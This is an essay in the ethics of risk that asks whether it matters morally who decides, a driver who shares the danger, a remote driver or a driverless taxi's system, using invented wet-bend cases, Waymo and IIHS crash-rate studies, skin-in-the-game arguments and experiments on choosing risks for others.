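# When it matters morally who decides: decision-makers who share the risk with the people affected

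## The question and the road cases that test it

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when people may expose one another to danger. Much of the discussion is about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the people who face it are also the ones who gain. A further question is about who decides. A pilot who flies into a storm shares the danger with the passengers, while a controller who approves the same route from the ground does not. If both have the same forecast and the odds are the same, does it matter morally which of them makes the choice?

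One answer is that it did not, because the odds determine whether a choice of route is good or bad, whoever makes it. People reject this answer for different reasons. Some think that a person in danger takes more care. Some think it unfair for a person who is safe to hand out risks to others. Others think that people have some latitude to save their own lives, that they owe duties to particular people such as their children, or that some deciders have no standing to choose at all.

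Driverless cars raise the question in practice. *A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles* starts from the observation that a vehicle which selects a trajectory also distributes risk among the people on the road, even if nobody meant it to. The vehicle itself has no life to lose. In this report, the *decider* is the person, organisation or machine that selects the act that settles who bears a risk. An *affected party* is anyone whose chance of harm depends on the decision, and there is *shared exposure* when the same decision could also harm the decider.

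### A wet bend

A car is rounding a wet bend when a pedestrian steps into the road. Braking in lane carries a 10% chance of killing the pedestrian and no risk to anyone in the car. Swerving into a wall carries no risk to the pedestrian but an 8% chance of killing each person in the car. These numbers are invented, and were chosen to be close enough that adding a second occupant changes which option causes fewer deaths on average.

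Six versions of the event differ in who is steering and who is aboard. In all six, braking endangers only the pedestrian.

| Case | Who decides | Who is in danger if the car swerves | Expected deaths from swerving | Expected deaths from braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Driver alone | The driver | The driver | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| B. Driver with her child | The driver | The driver and the child | 0.16 | 0.10 |
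| C. Hired driver with one adult passenger | The hired driver | The driver and the passenger | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| D. Driverless taxi with one passenger | The taxi's driving system | The passenger | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| E. Empty driverless taxi | The taxi's driving system | Nobody | 0 | 0.10 |
| F. Remote driver, one passenger in the car | A human steering from elsewhere | The passenger | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The expected number of deaths is the sum of each person's chance of dying. Someone who cared only about this number would swerve in A, D, E and F and brake in B and C. They would see no difference between A, D and F.

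The total of 0.16 expected deaths from swerving can arise in two ways. If a crash into the wall kills either both occupants or neither, swerving means an 8% chance of two deaths. If it can kill only one of them, swerving means a 16% chance of one death. In the first case, swerving is less likely than braking to kill anybody, and people disagree about whether that should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) reports the complaint that counting expected deaths leaves no room for special caution about large disasters. A 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths must rank as better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death, because the expected deaths are 0.0005 and 0.001. Another complaint is about fairness to individuals. Under this method, exposing one person to a 90% chance of death is better than exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance, because 0.9 is less than 1.

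Both complaints concern what the decider ought to choose. A person could accept them, stop using expected deaths as the measure, and still hold that it does not matter who decides. So the view that only the correctness of a decision matters does not depend on the figures in the table.

The table also counts every death as one, which makes B and C equal. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions attempts to measure health effects in quality-adjusted life years, which weigh both the length and the quality of a life. It notes that, according to critics, any single scale of this kind involves a controversial value judgement. B and C would differ on such a scale, since a child usually has more years to lose than an adult.

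Nobody on a real bend knows that the risk of death is 8%. Such a probability normally comes from the frequency of deaths in some class of similar events. Placani and Broadhead explain in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that the same event belongs to many classes, such as crashes into walls, crashes in the wet and crashes with an elderly driver, and each class may yield a different number. The six cases set this problem aside. They also assume that the human and the machine have the same evidence, although a real driving system might well see the pedestrian sooner.

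Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, complain that the ethics of driverless cars has been preoccupied with improbable dilemmas like this one, at the expense of more realistic problems. That would be a serious objection to using the bend to decide how to program a car. It has less force against using the bend as a controlled comparison that keeps the odds fixed and changes who decides. Ordinary driving also has cases with the same structure, since a car that keeps further from a cyclist and closer to oncoming traffic shifts a much smaller risk between much the same parties, many times a day.

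### Risk, exposure and imposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five technical meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the fact that a decision-maker knows the probabilities. Probability multiplied by severity is now the standard meaning in many disciplines, though it entered risk analysis only in 1975, with an American study of reactor safety. For one person on the bend, the useful meaning is the probability of death, so the passenger in D faces a risk of 8% if the taxi swerves. "Expected deaths" is a better name for the totals, because it distinguishes what a group faces together from what one individual faces.

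A person is *exposed* when her chance of harm depends on what the decider chooses. The driver in A is exposed even if she brakes, because one of her options would have put her in danger.

To *impose* a risk on someone is to choose an act that gives that person a higher chance of harm than another available act would have, when the choice is not that person's own. By this definition, braking imposes a 10% risk on the pedestrian in all six cases. Swerving imposes an 8% risk on the child in B and on the passenger in C, D and F. In A, swerving imposes no risk, because the driver *takes* the 8% risk and nobody else is exposed to it.

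Someone might object that this definition treats braking and swerving too much alike. The pedestrian was in danger as soon as she stepped out, so braking only leaves some of that danger in place, while swerving endangers people who were safe. This may be a good reason to favour the people in the car, but it holds whoever is steering, so it cannot by itself explain why it should matter who decides.

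People care about much more than probability and severity when they judge an imposed risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at a person below a tall building with throwing a brick off the building without looking. The moral difference between these acts is not obviously a difference in probability. According to the entry, an ethics of risk has to distinguish intentional from unintentional exposure. It also has to distinguish between people who run a risk voluntarily, people who have accepted a risk that someone else imposes, and people who have not accepted it. The driver who swerves in A runs her risk voluntarily. The passenger in D is harder to classify because she accepted the ordinary dangers of a taxi ride, and it is unclear whether those include a deliberate turn into a wall.

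Rights do not settle the matter quickly either. The same entry recounts Robert Nozick's question of how small the chance of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing it stops violating rights. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive through a town where anyone else lives. The entry suggests that each person has a right against such exposure, that other considerations can override this right, and that the hard problem is working out when they do. It also recommends looking at acts of taking and imposing risks rather than at probabilities alone, because acts have other properties that may matter morally, such as who contributes to the risk, how, and with what intentions.

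Some writers build such properties into the idea of risk itself. Placani and Broadhead describe a model that Jonathan Wolff proposed in 2006, which adds cause, fear, blame and shame to the usual hazard and probability. On this model, two equally dangerous situations can differ in how acceptable they are because of a difference in the agents who caused them, such as malice in one case and incompetence in the other. It does not follow that *sharing* the danger matters, since a reckless driver is also exposed to the danger they create.

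### Decider, risk-bearer and beneficiary

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One person can hold more than one of these roles, and a step in his method is to look for ethically troubling combinations. The three roles can be divided among one, two or three parties in exactly five ways.

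| Who holds which role | Example on the road |
|---|---|
| One party decides, bears the risk and benefits | A lone driver takes an icy, empty short cut to get home sooner |
| The decider bears the risk and someone else benefits | The driver in A swerves to spare the pedestrian |
| The decider benefits and someone else bears the risk | The driver in A brakes and leaves the pedestrian with a 10% risk |
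| One party decides for another, who both bears the risk and benefits | A driverless taxi takes the icy short cut so that its passenger arrives sooner |
| Three different parties decide, bear the risk and benefit | The taxi in D brakes or swerves |

Case A appears in two rows because the driver makes a sacrifice if she swerves and passes the danger to somebody else if she brakes. Case D stays in one row because the taxi's choice only swaps the roles of the passenger and the pedestrian.

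The idea of a decider who shares the risk is therefore ambiguous. The hired driver in C is in the same danger as the passenger, and whatever protects one of them from the wall protects the other. The pedestrian is in a different danger, because the option that is bad for the pedestrian is good for the people aboard. A decider who is exposed to risk can therefore have the same interests as one affected party and opposite interests to another. The driver in A has a motive to brake because her own life is at stake, and a decider who gains by endangering someone else is an obvious candidate for the troubling combinations that Hansson has in mind. The taxi in D has no such motive, although its maker may have a commercial one, since passengers are customers and pedestrians mostly are not.

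In Case E the taxi is empty, so swerving kills nobody, and braking would put a 10% risk on the pedestrian to save the owner's car. Hardly anyone will defend braking, and few will feel a need to ask who or what made the choice. That question arises only when there are lives at risk on both sides.

It may also matter whether the people affected took part in the decision. In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker defends a Participation Principle for economic projects in developing countries: the people affected by a risky decision must take part in making it. There is no time for such participation on a bend. The pedestrian has no say in any of the six cases, and neither do the passengers in C, D and F. Of the people whose lives are at stake, only the drivers in A, B and C take part, and each decides alone.

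### What "who decides" can mean

The phrase "who decides" combines three facts about a decision-maker: what it stands to lose, how it is related to the people affected, and what kind of agent it is. These can vary separately, so an argument based on one may not apply to the others.

Cases C and F help test whether it matters what the decider stands to lose. Both have a human at the controls and an adult passenger aboard, but C has two people in the car and F has one, because F's driver is remote. Adding a second passenger to F raises the expected deaths from swerving to 0.16, the same as in C. The remaining difference is that the driver in C could die in the crash and the driver in F could not. The remote driver may still lose a job or face a court, so "nothing to lose" must mean only that the driver is in no physical danger.

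For the decider's relation to the affected party, the pair to compare is B and C. Each has two people aboard, a driver in as much danger as the person beside her, and the same expected deaths. The driver in B is a parent. The driver in C has a contract with the passenger and perhaps a professional duty of care. (If the child's age is a distraction, make the child an adult.)

D and F differ only, or almost only, in the kind of agent that decides. In both, the decider is in no danger and the vehicle carries one stranger, but one decider is a human remote driver and the other is a taxi's driving system. Placani and Broadhead draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal responsibility from a fuller kind. A falling branch can be causally responsible for a broken window, but the fuller kind requires the capacity to understand what morality or law demands, to deliberate about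 it and to act on the result. The remote driver has that capacity. The driving system is a cause of whatever happens on the bend, but it is open to argument whether it is anything more, and whether the choice really belongs to the company that built or runs it.

A and D differ on all three counts at once, so F is needed between them. Moving from A to F takes the human decider out of danger and puts another person in her place. Moving from F to D replaces the human with a machine. Anyone who objects to D but not to F is objecting to the machine, while an objection to both would still apply if a person in an office steered every taxi.

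Still, the question is clearest in A and D. In both, braking carries a 10% risk of killing the pedestrian and swerving carries an 8% risk of killing the car's only occupant, so swerving lowers expected deaths by 0.02. Many people would admire the driver in A for turning into the wall, and many would forgive her for braking. It is much less clear that the taxi in D would deserve admiration for steering its passenger into the wall, or that it would need forgiveness for braking. The odds are the same, but swerving risks the decider's own life only in A.

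## When only the correctness of the decision matters

Someone can accept that only the driver in A risks her own life by swerving and still think that nobody's complaint should depend on it. On the correctness-only view, what matters about a decision is which option the decider picked and with what odds. Who picked it is irrelevant. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All that the people affected by a decision can claim is that the risk to them is low and justified.
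2. If a different decider picks the same act with the same odds, the risk to them is as low and as justified as before.
3. So the decider's identity gives them no ground for complaint.

"Low" has to mean low compared with the alternatives, not close to zero, because an 8% chance of death is enormous by the standards of ordinary driving. A risk is justified when there is a good enough reason to expose this person to it.

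Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. People who think it unfair for someone who is safe to impose risks on others reject premise 1, because they think the pedestrian can claim some reciprocity as well as a low risk. People who think the child in B has a special claim on her mother also reject premise 1. So do people who think a decision-maker needs standing, for instance because the decision-maker and the person affected must each have been able to end up in the other's place. Someone who believes in a prerogative to protect one's own life can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. If the driver in A brakes, she can say that swerving might have killed her. The driving system in D has no life to lose, so the same 10% risk to the pedestrian may be justified in A and unjustified in D.

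The idea that people take more care when they are in danger themselves is compatible with both premises. Someone who holds it thinks the odds usually change when a different person decides, which is a claim about how people behave.

The word "low" makes Premise 2 seem somewhat more plausible than it should. The risk is as low as before because the comparison holds the odds fixed. Whether it is as *justified* is disputed, and a defender of the view has to add that the reasons that justify a risk are equally good reasons for everyone. If swerving saves 0.02 expected deaths, that is as good a reason for a taxi driver to swerve as it is for a lone driver.

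Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, comes close to the position that only the correctness of the decision matters. He recommends that driverless cars choose manoeuvres as engineers manage other risks, by comparing the total of probability times magnitude for each option. He reproduces an example from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck, in which each risk's penalty is its probability times its magnitude, regardless of who does the calculation. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1.

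Goodall also sees problems with adding up risks. A car in the middle lane that drives farther from a truck on one side and closer to a small car on the other may lower total risk, but it shifts risk onto people in small cars without their consent. This objection is to what the car does and would apply equally to a human who drove the same way, so it doesn't support the idea that the decider's identity matters.

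### Keeping the odds fixed

A controlled comparison changes who decides and keeps the act, the odds and the outcomes fixed. Famous examples in philosophy often don't do this. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows the philosopher Frances Kamm, who describes the trolley problem as the question of why certain people, using certain methods, may kill a few to save more, while other people using other methods may not. Most people think that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to give organs to five others. These cases differ in both the person and the method. If the doctor and the bystander swapped places, most people would probably still accept turning the trolley and reject killing the patient, which slightly supports the view that only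 the correctness of the decision matters.

Everyday comparisons of humans and machines usually fail to show whether it matters in itself who decides, because the odds of a correct decision differ too. People who would rather have a human driver may think that software will mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. People who prefer the machine may be thinking of drunk drivers. Someone could have either worry and still believe that the decider's identity is irrelevant in itself. A fair test would be to tell people that the human and the machine have the same record, the same view of the road and the same options, and then ask whether they still mind which of them decides.

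The bend example is not a perfectly controlled comparison. A and D match well for the pedestrian, because somebody else decides in both. They match less well for the person in the car, who chooses the risk of swerving in A but has it imposed by the taxi in D. Anyone who thinks only correctness matters has to say that this makes no difference when the odds are equal.

### Scans, sums and storms

In some areas, the view that only correctness matters is very convincing. A patient with a shadow on a lung scan wants to know whether it is a tumour. If a radiologist and a program miss the same share of tumours and raise the same number of false alarms, it is hard to see what complaint she could have about which of them read the scan. Nobody thinks that the radiologist should share her risk. An engineer can check the load calculation for a bridge correctly without having to drive over it. A forecaster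 who predicts a storm from an office far inland does as well as one who lives by the harbour if their forecasts are equally accurate.

All of these tasks have a standard of success that does not depend on who decides. A radiologist's reading is correct if it matches whether the patient has a tumour, and a forecaster is accurate if, over many forecasts, storms come as often as she said they would. The decider's interests and ties also have no bearing on the correct answer. If the radiologist is the patient's sister, that may be a reason to ask a colleague, but only because worry could make her misread the scan.

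Only correctness matters for part of the decision on the bend. The estimate that braking carries a 10% chance of killing the pedestrian is a forecast, and the most accurate forecaster should make it. The disagreement is about how to act on the odds. A storm can raise the same question. Once the forecast is in, somebody may have to decide whether to open a sluice that floods one street and spares the rest of the town. On the correctness-only view, this question also has an answer that is the same for everyone. An opponent may think that a resident of that street is permitted to refuse to open it, but an official who lives on the hill is not. The scan doesn't help decide between these views, because nothing about the radiologist's life or family could change the right reading.

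### The verdict on A and D

If the measure is expected deaths, the correct choice is to brake in B and C and swerve in the rest. On the correctness-only view, these verdicts apply to whoever decides. If the driver in A should turn into the wall, so should the taxi in D and the remote driver in F. The mother in B should brake, but only because there are two people in her car, and the hired driver in C should brake for the same reason. In E, braking to save the empty car is the same mistake whether a person or a machine decides.

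The correct decision would still be the same in B as in C, and the same in A as in D, if risks were weighted differently. Goodall suggests that the value put on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If a risk counted in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, for instance, the pedestrian's 10% risk would outweigh two risks of 8%, and swerving would become correct in B and C too.

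This view does not easily explain why people react differently to A and D. A defender can reply that admiration and forgiveness are about the person, not the choice. Goodall points out that a driver who puts herself in slight danger to avoid a jaywalker protects someone to whom she owes no legal duty. She may deserve credit for that. A taxi that makes the same manoeuvre deserves none, but the manoeuvre is just as good. This reply seems right about swerving but is less satisfying about braking, because some people think that the driver in A does nothing wrong if she brakes, and so needs no forgiveness. If they are right, and the taxi in D has no similar permission, then A and D differ in what the decider may do, not only in how much credit it deserves.

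### Crash rates on real roads

The strongest practical support for the view that only correctness matters comes from crash rates. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an American road-safety body, wants people to judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles and not by one viral video. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he also complained that people expect these cars to be flawless but accept the record of human drivers.

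Most of the data concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and whose safety researchers publish much of the work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The largest reduction compared with human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) is consistent with this and includes every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares the mix of crash types and gives no rates.

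An outside comparison followed in July 2026 with *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal and supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts during the study period, while human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So the researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

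Crash rates also depend on where and when cars drive. In another Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars drive in dense areas and late at night more than the average car does. Human drivers with the same driving pattern would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. Waymo also publishes running totals, using peer-reviewed methods.

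| Comparison | Who did it | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in crashes (95% interval, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, without freeways | Injury: 81% (68–89%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo | 127 million, to September 2025 | Human drivers, matched for place, hour and day | Injury: 82% (77–88%); serious injury or death: 90% (78–100%) |
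| Waymo's running totals | Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers, matched for place | Injury: 82%; serious injury or death: 95% |

Waymo's injury result is considerably more credible because an outside group got nearly the same result, although both relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. The result may not apply to other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues also found that the reduction varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

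Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average does not make a driverless car "safe", because that average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Beating the average also does not show that the taxi is safer than a careful driver. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that collision counts leave out other dangers, such as driverless cars passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles.

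The evidence is thinnest for accidents like the one on the bend. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and only two happened on a wet road. For pedestrians, the interval runs from 97% below the human drivers' rate to 69% above it. Waymo's larger totals are more informative, with 7 crashes that injured pedestrians compared with 93 expected at the human benchmark rate. But the company accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths.

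Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 had nobody aboard. A car with a human driver always contains at least one person who can be hurt, the one making the decisions. So some of the reduction in injuries may come from the absence of a driver who shares the danger, which is what some people object to. Waymo replies that empty cars are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

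None of these studies is a controlled comparison of deciders. The researchers matched the roads and the hours to measure how far the odds differ, whereas a test of premise 2 needs the odds to be the same. The federal crash reports cannot even be used to compare D with F, because they put cars that a human steers remotely in the same category as cars that only receive remote advice.

### Outweighing an objection and refuting it

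An 82% reduction in injuries is a powerful reason to allow driverless taxis. It could be decisive even if people have a real objection to a machine making the decisions, but it would then outweigh their objection without refuting it. Suppose a firefighter breaks down a woman's door because that is the only way to reach a fire in the house behind hers. The firefighter acts rightly, but somebody owes the woman a new door because she had a claim that nobody should break hers. Her objection would be refuted if the door turned out not to be hers.

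One way to tell the two apart is to consider a smaller benefit. Suppose a passenger dislikes being driven by a machine and would accept it only if it cut injuries by more than 10%. She would take a driverless taxi that cut injuries by 82% but wait for a human driver if the reduction were only 5%, although her objection is equally strong in both cases. Someone who thinks only correctness matters would take the driverless taxi even at 5%, and would have no preference if human and machine were equally safe. Both would take the driverless taxi when the gain is as large as Waymo's figures suggest, so the popularity of driverless taxis would be poor evidence that the decider's identity is irrelevant.

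The same goes for moral objections. Nyholm reports that the philosopher John Harris finds it highly problematic for self-driving cars to make judgements about who lives or dies. Harris could accept every number in the table, agree that the cars should be on the road, and still be right that something is wrong with such judgements.

If an objection like his is outweighed but not refuted, there is still a reason to look for a way to keep the safety gain and remove what people object to, perhaps by having humans settle in advance what the car should do on the bend. Dilemmas like the bend are rare, and if a car detects the pedestrian early enough, there is no need to choose between her and its passenger. A fleet of driverless taxis could therefore keep almost all of its safety advantage over human drivers whatever its cars did in such cases, and whoever had made the decision.

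## Shared danger as a reason to take care

A passenger may prefer a driver who would suffer in the same crash, because she expects that driver to take more care. Her reason concerns the odds of a crash, so people who think that only the correctness of a decision matters can accept it too.

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, defend a very broad version of the claim. They propose that anyone whose actions could harm others, even with a small probability, should have to face some damage too, a stake popularly called "skin in the game". Their model is a rule from the code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian king of about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder had to die if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knew more about the house than the owner did and could save money where an inspector was unlikely to look, such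 as in the foundations.

Hammurabi's rule is a remedy for *moral hazard*, which arises when a person has less reason to avoid a risk because somebody else will bear the loss. Taleb and Sandis show how serious this can become when disasters are rare. Suppose a fund manager earns a bonus in every good year and loses his job, but no money, in the first disastrous one. If the chance of a good year is *p*, he will collect an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) bonuses before the disaster, which is 9 if *p* is 0.9 and 99 if *p* is 0.99. This average doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. He therefore does well out of a fund that nearly always makes a small profit, which gives him an excellent record before the disaster, but occasionally ruins its clients.

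Sharing the risk may also weed out bad decision-makers over time. According to Taleb and Sandis, bad drivers eventually leave the roads because they share the danger they create, whereas a bad forecaster with no money at stake can keep forecasting for years.

On this account, exposure to the risk matters only if it changes how people act. If the hired driver in C and the remote driver in F took every bend at the same speed and reacted equally well, nobody could object to F on this ground. Taleb and Sandis also think it unethical to keep the gains from a risk while passing the losses to others. That objection is about fairness, and it could be right even if exposure made nobody more careful.

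### A driver who gains by speeding

Suppose speeding on one trip is worth 1 unit to a driver and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. The crash would do 50,000 units of harm to the driver and 200,000 to other people, so the expected harm is 0.5 to the driver and 2 to everyone else. A purely selfish driver compares the gain of 1 with her own expected harm of 0.5 and speeds, although the total expected harm is 2.5. Her own share is only a fifth of that harm, so it gives her some reason to slow down, but not enough to outweigh the gain.

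Now suppose a court makes whoever caused the crash pay an amount *L*. The driver's expected loss becomes (50,000 + *L*)/100,000, which is greater than 1 if *L* is more than 50,000. A decider outside the car would not be injured, so their expected loss is only *L*/100,000, which is greater than 1 only if *L* is more than 100,000.

| | Driver in the car | Decider outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from speeding | 1 | 1 |
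| Expected loss from the decider's own injuries | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected loss to other people | 2 | 2 |
| Liability that stops a selfish decider | More than 50,000 | More than 100,000 |

A liability of 80,000 would deter the driver in the car but not the remote driver. A liability of 200,000, the full harm to others, would deter both. In principle, financial liability can therefore replace bodily danger as a deterrent in this example.

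Courts do not always find out who was at fault. If only half of those responsible ever pay, the two thresholds double, and the unexposed decider must face more than 200,000, which is more than the harm done to others. Many people could not pay that much, and insured people may not have to. Bodily exposure has a real advantage over liability here, because the driver's own injuries do not depend on a court's finding or her ability to pay, and insurance can compensate her for a broken spine but cannot undo it.

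Hardly any driver is purely selfish. A driver in the car will slow down without any threat of liability if she gives other people's losses more than a quarter of the weight of her own, because a quarter of their loss of 2, added to her own loss of 0.5, is 1. Someone deciding from outside the car would have to give them more than half the weight of her own. Exposure to the risk therefore reduces how much a driver has to care about others before she behaves well, and it makes the least difference to people who already care a lot.

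The example also casts doubt on selection. Someone who sped on 700 trips a year would have one extra crash in about 140 years, on average. Most such drivers would retire before a crash took them off the road, and the crashes that did so would often harm other people too. A licensing authority that counts speeding offences can act much sooner.

### When a driver's own safety is a poor guide

A driver can protect herself by driving carefully, but she can also do it by making other people bear more of the danger, most clearly by driving a heavy car. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%, for a given weight of one's own vehicle. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a summary of their 2011 working paper, reports that the data covered 4.8 million police-reported collisions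 in eight American states, of which 0.19% involved a death. This is therefore a large increase in a small risk. In ACCESS Magazine, Anderson and Auffhammer added that serious injuries in the struck vehicle rise by 17–20%, and that the Honda Civic has gained about 1,000 pounds since 1981.

They also found that the extra weight benefits the heavier car's occupants roughly as much as it harms people outside it. On these figures, buying a heavier car mostly moves danger from one family to another. Anderson and Auffhammer valued the total harm that vehicles do to other people in accidents at $136 billion a year in the United States, equivalent to a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon. Their working paper had put the figure for deaths at $1.08 a gallon. Buyers have their own safety at stake, and protecting it leads them to put others at risk.

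Safety equipment may cause a similar problem. In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to compulsory safety devices by driving less carefully. He concluded that the devices had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths, with almost no overall gain. In the speeding example, this could happen if an airbag reduced the driver's own loss in a crash from 50,000 to 20,000. Her expected loss from speeding would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so she would now speed to gain 0.3, which she would not have done before. Other people would still face an expected loss of 2.

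Later evidence counts against the claim that such effects cancel the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003 and concluded that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. This is a problem for the skin-in-the-game argument as well as for Peltzman's. If drivers do not become noticeably more reckless when they are safer, the danger to themselves may not have been what kept them careful. The inference is limited because a driver wearing a belt can still die in a crash, unlike someone operating the car remotely.

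The wet bend shows the same conflict within a single trip. Before the pedestrian steps out, the driver in A has a reason to approach slowly, and her caution protects them both. Afterwards, the driver's own safety gives her a reason to brake in lane, although that option has more expected deaths. The remote driver in F has less selfish reason to slow down beforehand, but no selfish reason to favour the passenger over the pedestrian afterwards. A pedestrian might want whoever is steering to have nothing at stake, as people usually want of a judge.

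Sharing the danger also does nothing to stop people who do not want to live. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. He was in as much danger as his passengers, and liability could not have deterred him either. Days later the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. This measure does not depend on a pilot's fears because it restricts what he can do alone.

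### Choosing risks for other people

These examples show that exposure can fail, but not how much it usually helps. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019), in *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, tested this more directly in an experiment that varied whether deciders had a stake of their own, using small sums of money. Each participant had nine euros and chose how much to invest. There was a two-thirds chance of losing the investment; otherwise, the participant got it back plus a gain of 2.5 times as much. Each euro invested therefore earned about 17 cents on average.

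In other rounds, participants acted as managers who chose one amount to invest for each of six anonymous clients. Managers sometimes had no stake and sometimes had nine euros invested on the same terms as the clients. In separate sessions, managers received a share of the clients' profits but bore none of their losses.

| What was at stake | Average investment out of €9 |
|---|---|
| The participant's own money only | €4.53 |
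| The clients' money only | €3.87 |
| The clients' money and an equal amount of the manager's | €3.92 |
| The clients' money, with 5% of profits going to the manager | €6.85 |
| The clients' money, with 50% of profits going to the manager | €6.03 |

Managers with no stake took slightly less risk for clients than for themselves, and giving them an equal stake made a difference of only five cents. That difference was not statistically significant, though with 140 participants the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Giving managers a share in the gains but not the losses did change their behaviour. At a 50% fee, every euro they invested cost the client 25 cents on average, yet they invested two thirds of the clients' money.

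The managers were probably not doing what they thought the clients wanted. When they had no stake, they invested less than they believed other people would invest for themselves, and when they took 5% of the profits, they invested more. Moral hazard also doesn't seem to depend on wishful thinking, since Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) found that people protected from losses took more risk without changing their beliefs about how risky the investment was. *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) used a larger and more varied sample and likewise found that people responded to incentives to take risks for others with little apparent concern for them.

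In the road cases, then, two remote drivers may behave quite differently if one earns a fixed salary and the other earns a bonus for each early arrival. The salaried driver resembles a manager with no stake, while the driver on a bonus resembles a manager who shares only the profits. A driver in the car also resembles the second manager if her bonus is worth more to her than the added danger. If a remote driver speeds because of the bonus, it would be a mistake to blame the speeding on her being remote.

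However, a low investment is not necessarily a careful one. Investing made money on average, so a manager who wanted the most money for the clients would have invested everything. Füllbrunn and Luhan treat caution as the responsible choice, which is debatable for investing and more plausible for speeding. Their results are therefore clearer evidence of when people take more risk for others than of when people choose well.

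The wider literature does not suggest that people are generally reckless with others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people chose for others and for themselves (average difference 0.009 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.092 to 0.109). People took less risk for others in medical decisions and more in decisions about relationships. Eriksen found a weak tendency to take less risk with other people's money, even though participants expected everyone else to take more, so people may overestimate how careless others are with what is not theirs.

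Choices about physical safety are closer to the driver's case than choices about money are. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) compared choices for oneself and for others in scenarios about physical danger, on the theory that people choose more cautiously for others where society values caution. The title suggests that people were more cautious for others. But people who read a scenario at a desk know that nobody will die, and they have time to think about how a responsible person would answer. None of this work measures the attention of a tired driver at the end of a long shift, when fear for one's own life might make the most difference.

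### Remote driving and the substitutes for exposure

Hammurabi's builder did not live in the house, so its collapse would hurt him only because the law punished him for it. The oldest example of skin in the game is therefore an example of liability. Taleb and Sandis accept that the penalty need not match the harm. They cite an argument in the Babylonian Talmud that "an eye for an eye" cannot be literal, because a blind man who blinded others would escape punishment. On their view, a service provider may face a different loss from the client, such as a payment, as long as it is large enough to discourage carelessness.

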